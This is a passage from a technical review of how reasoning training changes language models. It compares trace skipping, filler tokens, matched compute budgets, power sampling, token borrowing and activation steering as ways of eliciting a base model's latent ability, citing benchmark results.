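Another way to shorten a reasoning-trained model's answer is to skip the trace and keep the written solution that follows it. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. The model normally writes its trace between two markers and then writes the solution. They filled that space with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, and the model went straight to the solution.

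On two formal theorem-proving benchmarks, the model did about as well without its usual trace as with it, using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On most mathematics and coding benchmarks, it did worse without the trace when given a single attempt. The gap narrowed as Ma and colleagues allowed more attempts and counted a problem as solved if any succeeded (pass@k, for k attempts). At the largest k they tried, the model did as well without the trace as with it on every benchmark, using 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens.

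They also gave both modes the same token budget and forced a final answer when it ran out. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), with 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% when it skipped the reasoning trace and 28.9% when it began one. With about 3,500 tokens, single attempts were more accurate with the trace.

Both scores at 700 tokens come from the same weights, so C can differ by 22 points depending on how the evaluator enforces the budget. The lower score reflects a problem with C noted earlier, that a trace cut short may not have reached an answer. A model that goes straight to the solution can often finish it within the budget.

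Skipping the reasoning trace reduces the amount of written reasoning but doesn't remove it. The model still writes out its solution step by step, and each step can help with the next, so the higher figure doesn't show what the model can do without reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, skipping the trace hardly reduced the number of tokens, and the usual mode did better even at low token budgets.

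Ma and colleagues also compared the model with Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but no special training in long reasoning. Even without its trace, the reasoning-trained model did much better on theorem proving, on the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025 and on LiveCodeBench. On AMC and a set of Olympiad problems, the ordinary model caught up as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that training on R1's traces also improved the model's shorter solutions to some hard problems. But this comparison did not equalise token use. DeepSeek also started from a different model, not Qwen-32B-Instruct, so the difference between the two models compared is only a rough estimate of C − A.

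### Dots, numbers and repeated questions

A model that answers at once lacks both the extra computation that a reasoning trace's tokens would allow and the intermediate results written in them. Filler tokens supply only the extra computation. The evaluator inserts a fixed string, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The network processes every added token, but the string is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any of them.

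Early tests found little benefit from filler text. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reported that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from it. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cited similar results but warned against extrapolating them to larger models, because the results did not show whether transformers were unable to use filler or had merely not learned to. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with special training on problems whose parts can be computed in parallel.

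More recent models benefit from filler without any such training. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, Greenblatt found that filler greatly improved the most capable models' immediate answers to questions that link several facts. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. Repetition also lets the model process the question's opening words in light of the whole question, but this is probably not the main reason it helps, because counting gave a similar improvement. Brauer and colleagues report from Greenblatt's work that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked facts from 18% to 34%.

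Brauer and colleagues examined what happens at the filler positions in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Neither had been trained with RL to reason in writing. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations, and from 54% to about 72% on questions that add a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.

The researchers used the logit lens, which translates the network's internal vectors into the tokens they most resemble. When the model had to add two recalled facts, the first appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both facts usually still appeared but the sum was missing.

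To check that the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored internal vectors for the dots from one question into the run for another. In one set of 500 pairs, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of tokens for the second, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. Since the dots were identical, the difference must have come from what the network had computed at those positions.

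This is consistent with the theoretical result that dots add no serial steps. Filler seems to give the model more room to compute within one ordinary pass. In the equation task, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

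Some of the benefit of filler may not come from extra computation on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on three kinds of task and found gains of up to 13 points from filler. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. Filler still improved multiplication, so in that setting the gain could not have come from work on the particular numbers.

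Filler can also change how a model responds. Lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 91% to nearly zero, and the model wrote long outputs instead of keeping to the short answer format. Filler experiments are therefore an imperfect test of whether a model can compute over tokens that carry no useful content, especially when the result depends on which filler the evaluator chose.

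In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) found gains in much smaller models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They inserted spaces, full stops and other common characters as filler before the answer to multiple-choice questions. The smallest model gained the most, up to 12.4 points. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy almost always fell to 20–30%, about what guessing among four options would give.

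Jang and colleagues think that small models use the filler to make up for their limited capacity, but Greenblatt saw the large improvements in the most capable models. They may have observed different effects. A small model might do better on multiple-choice questions because the extra characters change how it responds to the format. Blocking attention from the filler to the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did, would help to settle this.

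Filler can help even a model that already does well. Five hundred counting tokens raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by 12 points from a baseline of 77%. Evaluators who report immediate answers should therefore say whether they used filler and how much, because the amount of computation can vary even when the model writes no reasoning.

### One model family before and after

Brauer and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, a later Kimi model trained to reason, with an empty thinking block. Comparing it with Kimi K2 gives something close to A and C, with and without filler.

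| Task | Filler | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two recalled facts | None | 27% | 39% |
| | Added | 36% | 48% |
| System of equations | None | 18% | 31% |
| | Added | 36% | 46% |

The later model scored 10 to 13 points higher in every row. Neither model could write out its reasoning, so longer traces can't explain the difference. Something in the weights had improved, but reasoning training may not have been the cause, since a later release may also have had more general training or contain more factual knowledge.

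Filler helped the two models by similar amounts, 9 points each on the first task and 18 and 15 points on the second. So the ability to use filler doesn't seem to depend on reasoning training. Jang and colleagues found that models learn to use the extra positions gradually during pretraining and instruction training. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the ability in Qwen3-235B with both RL and SFT, but neither produced a benefit from filler that held up in later tests.

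If C is clearly above A in a clean before-and-after test, training has changed the weights in a way that helps even without a longer answer. That is evidence against the view that training only teaches a model to write more. It is not yet evidence that training created a capability, because *Thinking Leakage* found that training can also improve short answers by bringing out behaviour the model already had in another mode.

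When C equals A, the result is much less informative. In the "raspberry" example, the model corrected its first count when it had to continue. A model that has to answer at once has no first count to go back to, so training could make it much better at checking its work without changing its immediate answers. Training could also teach it when to abandon a method or how to keep a long calculation in order without changing those answers. Because a fixed short budget excludes these skills, measuring them requires a comparison in which the base model also has a long budget.

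## Giving the base model as much computation as the trained one

A matched-budget comparison (D − B in the table of four scores) should give both models the same amount of computation, but there are several ways to measure computation. A base model can get as much as its trained counterpart by one measure and a thirtieth as much by another.

### What an evaluator can match

An evaluator can give the base and trained models the same token limit, or match them on the number of tokens they actually write, the arithmetic needed to write those tokens, the length of the longest chain in which each token can use the previous one, the time taken, or the money spent. Suppose the 32-billion-parameter model from the first section has 60 layers, and an evaluator has it write either 32 separate answers of 500 tokens each or one answer of 16,000 tokens.

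| | 32 answers of 500 tokens | One answer of 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Arithmetic operations | about 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Longest chain of tokens | 500 | 16,000 |
| Successive layers in that chain | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| Passes to wait for, if separate answers run side by side | 500 | 16,000 |

Attention makes the long answer take about a quarter more arithmetic. The larger difference is in serial length, which is 32 times as great.

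Giving both models the same token limit may not even equalise the number of tokens they write. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a four-billion-parameter Qwen base model and its RL-trained version write up to 8,192 tokens on AIME problems. The base model wrote 3,248 tokens on average and the trained one wrote 6,504, about twice as many.

Evaluators also have to decide which tokens to count. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) counted only tokens inside the reasoning trace. With the trace switched off, their tables listed a budget of zero no matter how many answers the model wrote. Yet a vote over three such answers raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 23.3% to 33.3%.

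The main experiment tested different ways of dividing a budget of reasoning tokens, using models that already reasoned at length. With 24,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 when it wrote one trace and 63.3% when it voted over three traces of 8,000. It scored 80.0% with four calls of 6,000, the last of which read the three earlier answers and wrote a final one. The corresponding scores on AIME 2025 were 60.0%, 60.0% and 73.3%. But an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces did no better with four calls than with one trace on either exam. These differences are at most five problems. Qwen3-8B did best with a mixture of parallel and serial work, which suggests that an evaluator who tries only one way of using the budget may underestimate B.

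### Up to 256 answers from ordinary models

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; titled *Think Deep, Think Fast* in the version for ICML 2026) tested whether ordinary models could catch up with reasoning-trained ones if they had much more computation. The ordinary models had instruction training but no special training in long reasoning. They were GPT-4o-mini, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion. The main reasoning models were QwQ-32B-Preview and five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH collection), AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

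The simplest method was a majority vote. The researchers drew up to 256 answers per question from each ordinary model and 100 from each reasoning model, and took the most common final answer. They also tried best-of-N, in which the model graded each of its answers three times and submitted the one with the highest average grade. In sequential revision, the model criticised its latest answer and wrote a new one. Other methods had the model plan before answering, alternate between solving and checking, or combine several responses. None of the methods used a separately trained grader.

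The ordinary models improved with more computation but levelled off below the reasoning models, even with ten or more times as much computation. Wang and colleagues call this plateau the "reasoning floor". Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for example, was competitive with the R1-distilled version of Llama 70B only when the computation budget was very small.

They also ran the reverse test, cutting the reasoning models' traces short and asking for an immediate answer. Accuracy fell as the traces got shorter, eventually to about the level of the ordinary models. In the table's notation, C fell to around A, while B stayed well below D. The trained weights and the additional tokens each achieved little without the other, which is the pattern expected from a large interaction.

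The truncation test may exaggerate that pattern. Ma and colleagues found that, at the same small budget, a reasoning-trained model could score 22 points higher when it skipped its reasoning trace than when the evaluator cut the trace short. So C might be above A if the model answered in a way suited to a small budget.

### How far the floor depends on the method

Wang and colleagues conclude that giving a model more computation when it answers cannot replace training that builds reasoning into its weights. Their results support a narrower claim, because the level at which a score stops rising depends partly on how the evaluator chooses among the answers.

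A vote converges on a model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%, with its other answers scattered, a vote over 256 attempts is right only about 3% of the time. If the right answer appears in 2% of attempts, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 256 is correct, but the vote will almost never select it. Researchers already knew that base models often catch up with RL-trained ones when any correct attempt counts (pass@k with a large k). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a trained grader might help ordinary models close more of the gap.

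The additional computation was also mostly parallel. The proof on long and short traces showed that many short attempts can fail at a task that one long trace would solve, so their failure is weak evidence about the weights. Sequential revision lets later text build on earlier text, and the ordinary Llama model sometimes did better with such methods than with voting. But the researchers had the budget to run the sequential methods only once, and all the criticism came from the model itself. They did not have an ordinary model write one continuous trace as long as a reasoning model's.

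They attribute the reasoning models' advantage to reinforcement learning (RL), but DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models by supervised fine-tuning on traces R1 had written. A model trained by RL on its own attempts has no stronger model to learn from. The comparison therefore shows more about what distillation adds than about what RL adds.

Even so, the results count against the claim that these models could do it all along, if "could" means that taking a vote over enough ordinary attempts would give the right answer.

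### Sampling the texts a model finds most probable

An evaluator can also use the model's own probabilities to choose among whole solutions, instead of voting on final answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced one such method, power sampling, which needs no training, no grader and no correct answers. Karan and Du were testing the idea that RL mainly "sharpens" a base model, making probable texts more probable and improbable ones rarer. If that is all RL does, sharpening the base model directly should give similar scores.

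Let p(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a complete text x. Power sampling aims to draw texts with probability

p(x)^α / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Karan and Du used α = 4. A text that is twice as probable as another under the base model then becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as probable.

This differs from lowering the temperature, a common setting that sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first token A has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one continuation. The first token B has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three continuations, each with an overall probability of 0.2. With α = 4,

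- power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048, so it starts with A 84% of the time;
- low temperature gives A the same weight but gives B 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, so it starts with B 84% of the time.

Power sampling favours an opening that leads to one very likely solution over an opening that leads to several less likely ones. This may help with reasoning, where a promising first step can leave the model with no good way to continue.

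Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du therefore used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution using only the ratio between two probabilities. Their procedure has four steps.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of ¼.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
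3. The program replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′|x)]), where q(x′|x) is the probability of getting x′ by rewriting x. Otherwise it keeps x.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block and the process starts again, up to a maximum of 3,072 tokens.

The q terms correct for some versions being easier to produce than others. With enough rewrites, the final texts would follow the intended distribution exactly. Power sampling is near the bottom of the scale proposed earlier, which ranks interventions by how much information they give the model, because it gives none about the problem or about how to reason.

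It does use a lot of computation. When the text is k blocks long, a rewrite replaces half of it on average. If N is the number of rewrites per block, B the block size and T the final length, the rewrites add up to about N·T²/(4B) tokens. Dividing by T gives the cost relative to ordinary sampling,

N·T/(4B) = (10 × 679)/(4 × 192) ≈ 8.8,

for the average length of 679 tokens on MATH-500. This leaves out some smaller terms. A fuller formula, 1 + N(T/B + 1)/4, from Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, gives about 12. The relative cost also grows with length. With the same settings, a final text of 16,000 tokens would take over 200 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

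On MATH-500, power sampling raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with no instruction training, from 49.6% to 74.8%. The same model scored 78.5% after RL on other problems from MATH, so power sampling closed 87% of the gap. Low temperature alone, which requires no additional computation, raised the score to 69.0%, closing 67% of the gap.

The trained model in this comparison did not reason at length. Its answers averaged 671 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model and 679 for the base model with power sampling. The experiment is good evidence that RL of this kind mostly makes a model more likely to produce its better short solutions, but it is much weaker evidence about training that teaches a model to write thousands of tokens. The computation was also unequal, with the base model using roughly ten times as much as the trained one.

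### Less waiting, more computation

Rewriting is slow because each decision has to wait for the last. Power-SMC, the method that Azizi and colleagues introduced in February 2026, aims at the same distribution but keeps 64 partial solutions in progress at once. Each starts with an equal weight. After every token, the program multiplies a solution's weight by

Σ p(v)⁴,

the sum of the fourth powers of the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next token v. If one token had a probability of 0.9, the factor is about 0.66. If four tokens had 0.25 each, it is only 0.016. A solution therefore loses weight whenever the model is unsure how to continue. Every 64 tokens, the program checks whether a few solutions carry most of the weight. If so, it copies those and drops the lightest. At the end it picks one solution at random, in proportion to the weights.

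On Qwen2.5-7B, this took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for the original procedure in the same software. MATH-500 accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 70.6% for the original procedure and 74.0% for the RL-trained model. The base model writes 64 solutions for every one the trained model writes, but modern processors can do most of that work in parallel, so it hardly affects the waiting time. An evaluator who matched the two models on waiting time would therefore consider the comparison nearly fair, despite the extra computation.

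*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the original procedure by rewriting only where the model was uncertain. The method skips any block in which every token was an easy choice. In the other blocks, it starts rewriting just before a difficult choice and tries five alternatives at a time. It ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original procedure in the same software. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it scored 75.8% on MATH-500 and 42.4% on GPQA Diamond, where the RL-trained model had scored 78.5% and 39.9%. The method's scores are the best from four settings of the uncertainty threshold, so they somewhat overstate its performance. In repeat tests with eight random seeds, it kept its advantage over the original procedure on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

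The faster variant of their method also shortens the wait without necessarily reducing computation. With five alternatives and ten rounds, it can generate up to 50 tokens for each token of the final answer if it skips no blocks.

### Selection or sharpening

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026) that these methods work by searching for highly probable text, not by sampling from p^α as their inventors said. With a realistic number of rewrites, the original procedure rarely accepts a new version unless it is more probable than the old one, and it soon gets stuck. In one run of Power-SMC, the 64 solutions were about as diverse as eight would be after 64 tokens, and by the end they had just six distinct beginnings among them.

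To test this explanation, Talwar and colleagues tried a simpler, heuristic search. They ran 16 solutions side by side at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH-500 with this search, compared with 70.6% with Power-SMC and 63.1% with low temperature alone. The instruction-tuned version scored 76.9% with either search. On GPQA, the simple search did worse than Power-SMC on all three models, but choosing the most probable of several complete answers did slightly better.

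They also aimed at p^α more directly, by changing the weights. The formula for RL with a penalty, given earlier, multiplies each response's base probability p₀ by exp(R/β). If the reward R is β(α − 1) · log p₀, the result is

p₀ · exp((α − 1) · log p₀) = p₀^α.

Training a model to prefer its own probable texts therefore leads to the power distribution. When the researchers trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its answers became so short that the researchers reported no score. With the instruction-tuned version, the method worked better than any of the searches, reaching 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA.

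The collapse follows from the target, because each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 500-token answer is about 38,000 times as probable as a 600-token answer. Under p⁴ it is about 2 × 10¹⁸ times as probable. There are many more long texts than short ones, which partly offsets this, but sharpening still shifts probability towards shorter texts. Azizi and colleagues noticed something similar with Qwen3-4B, a model trained to reason at length, whose reasoning tended to end too soon when they sharpened strongly from the first token. Power-SMC still improved this model's scores, which they attribute to its gradual increase of α over the first 100 tokens, originally introduced to keep the weights stable.

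Power sampling is therefore an odd substitute for training that makes answers longer. The closer a sampler comes to its stated target, the more it may discourage the long traces that such training produces. The scores are still evidence for elicitation, at least on problems with short solutions. The base model's more probable solutions were right more often than its typical ones, and a search could find those solutions without access to the correct answers.

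### All, part or none of the gap

Lowering the temperature takes no extra computation, so it is a fairer baseline than ordinary sampling for judging what the extra computation achieved. The table shows how much of the remaining gap power sampling closed. The first six rows come from Karan and Du, and the last three from Zhang and colleagues, who used a temperature of 0.6 rather than ¼. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

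| Task | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% | all |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% | all |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% | 78% |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% | 29% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 61% |
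| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% | 70% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% | 27% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% | 19% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% | 18% |

Extra computation closed the whole gap only on programming problems, where the RL had used only mathematics. The gap there was small to begin with, perhaps because training on one subject does little for another. In tests by Azizi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0% on HumanEval with ordinary sampling, already above the RL-trained model's 56.1%. With power sampling, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct (not in the table) also beat its RL-trained version, but RL had raised its MATH-500 score by less than one point and lowered its HumanEval score.

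The gap can also disappear if the evaluator counts any correct attempt as a success. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with its RL-trained version on MATH-500 in this way, using 24 sampling settings. With up to four attempts each, the base model did not match the trained one under any setting. It did so under two settings with eight attempts and under 13 settings with 16 attempts. When heavier search methods were also included, for every budget from 1 to 16 attempts there was at least one method that let the base model match the trained one. But the budgets counted attempts, not tokens, and the heavier methods took most of the processor time. A user who doesn't know which attempt is correct also wouldn't benefit from these scores.

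Extra computation closed part of the gap on mathematics and science questions, where the score depends on a single final answer. Voting also helped the ordinary models in the study by Wang and colleagues on MATH-500, AIME and GPQA, but beyond a certain point, more answers did not improve their scores further.

Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME for Qwen3-4B-Base or Qwen3-8B-Base. This is the clearest case where extra computation did not reliably help.

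Part of the pattern may come from how much the training lengthened the answers. In Karan and Du's experiments, RL lengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers by only 12%, and choosing among short solutions could replace much of RL's effect. The RL-trained Qwen3-4B wrote twice as much as its base model on AIME, and the same method replaced little or none of the effect. These studies also differ in their models, the amount of RL and the difficulty of the problems, so length may not be the main reason. To find out, an evaluator would have to make the base model write a single trace as long as the trained model's, which none of these experiments did.

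## Making the base model reason at length by intervention

The simplest way to get a long trace from a base model is to stop it from finishing. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, did this with the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B, using budget forcing as in the s1 experiments. On AIME 2025, its average answer length grew from 1,103 to 8,003 tokens, but its score fell from 8.3% to 7.1%. On AMC problems, its score fell from 57.2% to 49.1%.

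The output limit was 8,192 tokens, so many of these answers were probably cut off before reaching a conclusion. Still, this model gained nothing from length alone, so by the strict test proposed earlier, it lacked something other than the space to reason at length.

Other experiments add a little more. They leave the base model's weights alone, change its output or its internal activations at certain points while it writes, and measure how much of the trained model's gain appears. The usual measure is the recovery rate,

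R = (score with the intervention − base score) / (trained score − base score).

A rate of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means the base model matches the trained model. The rates of two interventions can't be added, because both may help with the same problems. The rate is also unstable when training improved the score only slightly. If the gap between the two models is two points, a one-point change in the base model's score moves the rate by 50 percentage points.

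### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues, whose power sampling tests appeared in the previous section, tried a series of interventions on Qwen3-4B-Base. They had also trained a version of the model by RL alone, with no example solutions. During that training, the median attempt grew from 521 tokens to 3,917, and the share of attempts without a valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%. They tested both models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. RL raised the score from 10.00% to 19.32%.

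In their main intervention, both models read the same text at every step, and a program compares the next token that each considers most probable. If the two agree, the program samples the next token from the base model. If they differ, it inserts the trained model's choice, and both models continue from there. The program used the trained model's token at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times per response. The score rose to 18.44%, so

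R = (18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) ≈ 90.5%,

with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. The same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain on MATH-500 for three pairs of models, including an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and a small Llama model.

The borrowed tokens also lengthened the base model's responses from an average of 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504. The comparison is therefore closer to a matched compute budget than the sampling experiments were, although running two models at every step roughly doubles the computation.

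One AIME problem shows what a borrowed token can do. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, answering 118 in two of them. One of the successful responses with borrowed tokens had just reached a total of 118 when the two models' most probable next tokens differed. The base model's would have started a new heading, but the trained model's was "Wait", and a sentence about checking for overlap followed. The base model wrote most of the check itself, found the shared pair and answered 117. With borrowed tokens, it solved the problem in 10 of 16 attempts, and the trained model solved it in 15.

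The intervention doesn't always work. In a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the response assumed that the diagonals lay along the axes, though they didn't have to. A borrowed "Wait" prompted the model to check this assumption, but the response kept it and got the wrong answer. Neither model solved that problem in any attempt.

### The first word and the later ones

Every response with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested how well the base model would do if they started its response with that word and gave it no other help. The table shows this result and several others on the same 120 problems.

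| Intervention on the base model | pass@1 | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 0% |
| Power sampling at uncertain positions only | 9.84% | −2% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% | −59% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own most probable token wherever the two models differ | 14.74% | 51% |
| The trained model's token wherever the two models differ | 18.44% | 90.5% |

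A fixed first word carries no information about any particular problem, so any ability it brings out was already in the base model. The 35% figure is imprecise. Extending the opening to "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. Part of the gain may come simply from getting the base model to start on the problem. In 43% of responses, "Alright" replaced the token "Assistant", which suggests that the model was continuing the chat format instead.

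The later tokens matter more, adding 5.2 points after the same opening, or 56% of the RL gain. Using the base model's preferred token at those positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's choices rather than from avoiding unlucky samples.

Few of those choices look like reflection. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems the base model had missed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, 75% were ordinary changes of wording. Opening words, pause words such as "Wait", and the prefix "Re-" together made up 2.6%.

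Inserting reflective words by rule lowered accuracy. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever the base model started a heading straight after a formula, and the score fell by more than half. Another inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the model's five most probable tokens. All 282 responses that received six or more insertions under this rule were wrong, although the trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per response and does well. Combining the opening "Alright" with forced uses of "Wait" reduced accuracy to 0.26%. A rule based only on the form of the text is as likely to interrupt correct reasoning as to catch a mistake.

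On AIME, power sampling raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. On MATH-500, it improved the average score, but the model solved only 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 408 under ordinary sampling. So power sampling mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

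The base model's uncertainty indicates where RL will change its token probabilities most. Zhang and colleagues marked the 10% of positions where those probabilities had changed most, then tried to predict them from the base model's uncertainty. Their best predictor ranked a marked position above an unmarked one up to 98% of the time. But resampling from the base model at such positions didn't help, as the table shows. The token to put there comes from the trained model.

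### How Venhoff and colleagues steer a base model

The borrowed tokens in that experiment could be any in the vocabulary. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) let the trained model choose only among a few general behaviours. They published a first version in October 2025 and a substantially revised one for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

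They began by finding the behaviours. Reasoning-trained models answered 12,102 exam questions from many subjects, which produced 430,122 sentences of reasoning. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the network's internal vectors at one layer into a single vector x. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses x into a short list of numbers z and rebuilds it:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b₁)), x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

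TopK keeps the three largest numbers in the list and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt vector x̂ as close to x as possible. Because the list has only 5 to 50 entries, each entry has to represent a broad difference between sentences, and the researchers treat these differences as categories of reasoning. Another language model named each category after reading examples from it, with names such as "problem decomposition" or "metacognitive self-prompts".

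The categories are fairly stable. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder from five random starting points, 93% of the categories matched on average. Their meaning is less certain. A person labelled 15 categories without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets agreed fully in eight cases and partly in six. The person tended to describe the subject matter ("calculate physical properties") where the model's label described a kind of reasoning ("applying known formulas").

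The next stage was to find a direction in the base model's internal activations for each category. In the ICML version, the researchers collected solutions by a reasoning-trained model to 9,794 questions. The base model read each solution and predicted every next token, and they kept the positions where its best guess was wrong. They trained one vector V for each category c to correct those guesses, along with a small network that reads the base model's internal state h and sets the strength α. At a steered position they add

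α(h, c) · V_c

to the base model's activations.

The base model generates the text, and a classifier determines which vector to add. In the first version, the reasoning-trained model processes the text as it is generated, and the autoencoder uses that model's activations to identify the kind of step that should come next. In the ICML version, an autoencoder category still triggers each intervention.

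In one example, the problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The unsteered base model got it wrong. The steered model first got a maximum of 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and began trying values. With a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, it reached the correct answer, 17. The researchers steered about 12% of its tokens.

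The ICML version reports that steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by RL. These were four Open-Reasoner-Zero models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each paired with a Qwen2.5 base model. The tests were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 and a further 1,000 problems from MATH. For models distilled from R1, steering recovered only 11% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 8.5% with the further MATH problems included.

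### From 91% to two different figures

The first version's headline figure was that steering closed "up to 91%" of the gap between the base and reasoning models. This came from one pair of models on one test, MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4%, the steered model 84.4%, and the reasoning-trained QwQ-32B 86.4%. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. But the first version included no model trained by RL alone, because the other four reasoning models were distilled and the later version classes QwQ as a mixture of distillation and RL.

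The earlier version's results for the distilled models ranged from 0% to 82% and averaged about 42% over GSM8K and MATH-500. The later ICML version has much better evidence about RL, but its corresponding average for the distilled models is only 11%.

The method had changed too, so we can't attribute the drop to one cause. In the first version, the program tried several steering strengths at each step and kept the token to which the reasoning-trained model assigned the highest probability, so that model directly influenced the choice of words. In the later version, a small network that reads only the base model's state sets the strength, which is an improvement.

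The first version also used a general vector, the same for all categories, trained on whole solutions. Tests with parts of the method removed show how much it contributed on QwQ's pair:

- with the general vector alone, the score was 76.8%, a recovery rate of 58%;
- with the general vector and categories picked at random, it was 77.8%, or 63%;
- with the categories picked by the classifier, it was 84.4%, or 91%.

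Choosing the right behaviour at the right time therefore added 6.6 points, or 29% of the gap. In this test, a change that was the same for every problem added about twice as much, although the paper's title emphasises timing. That result is arguably more interesting for the question of elicitation, because a fixed vector, like the word "Alright", can't adapt to the problem.

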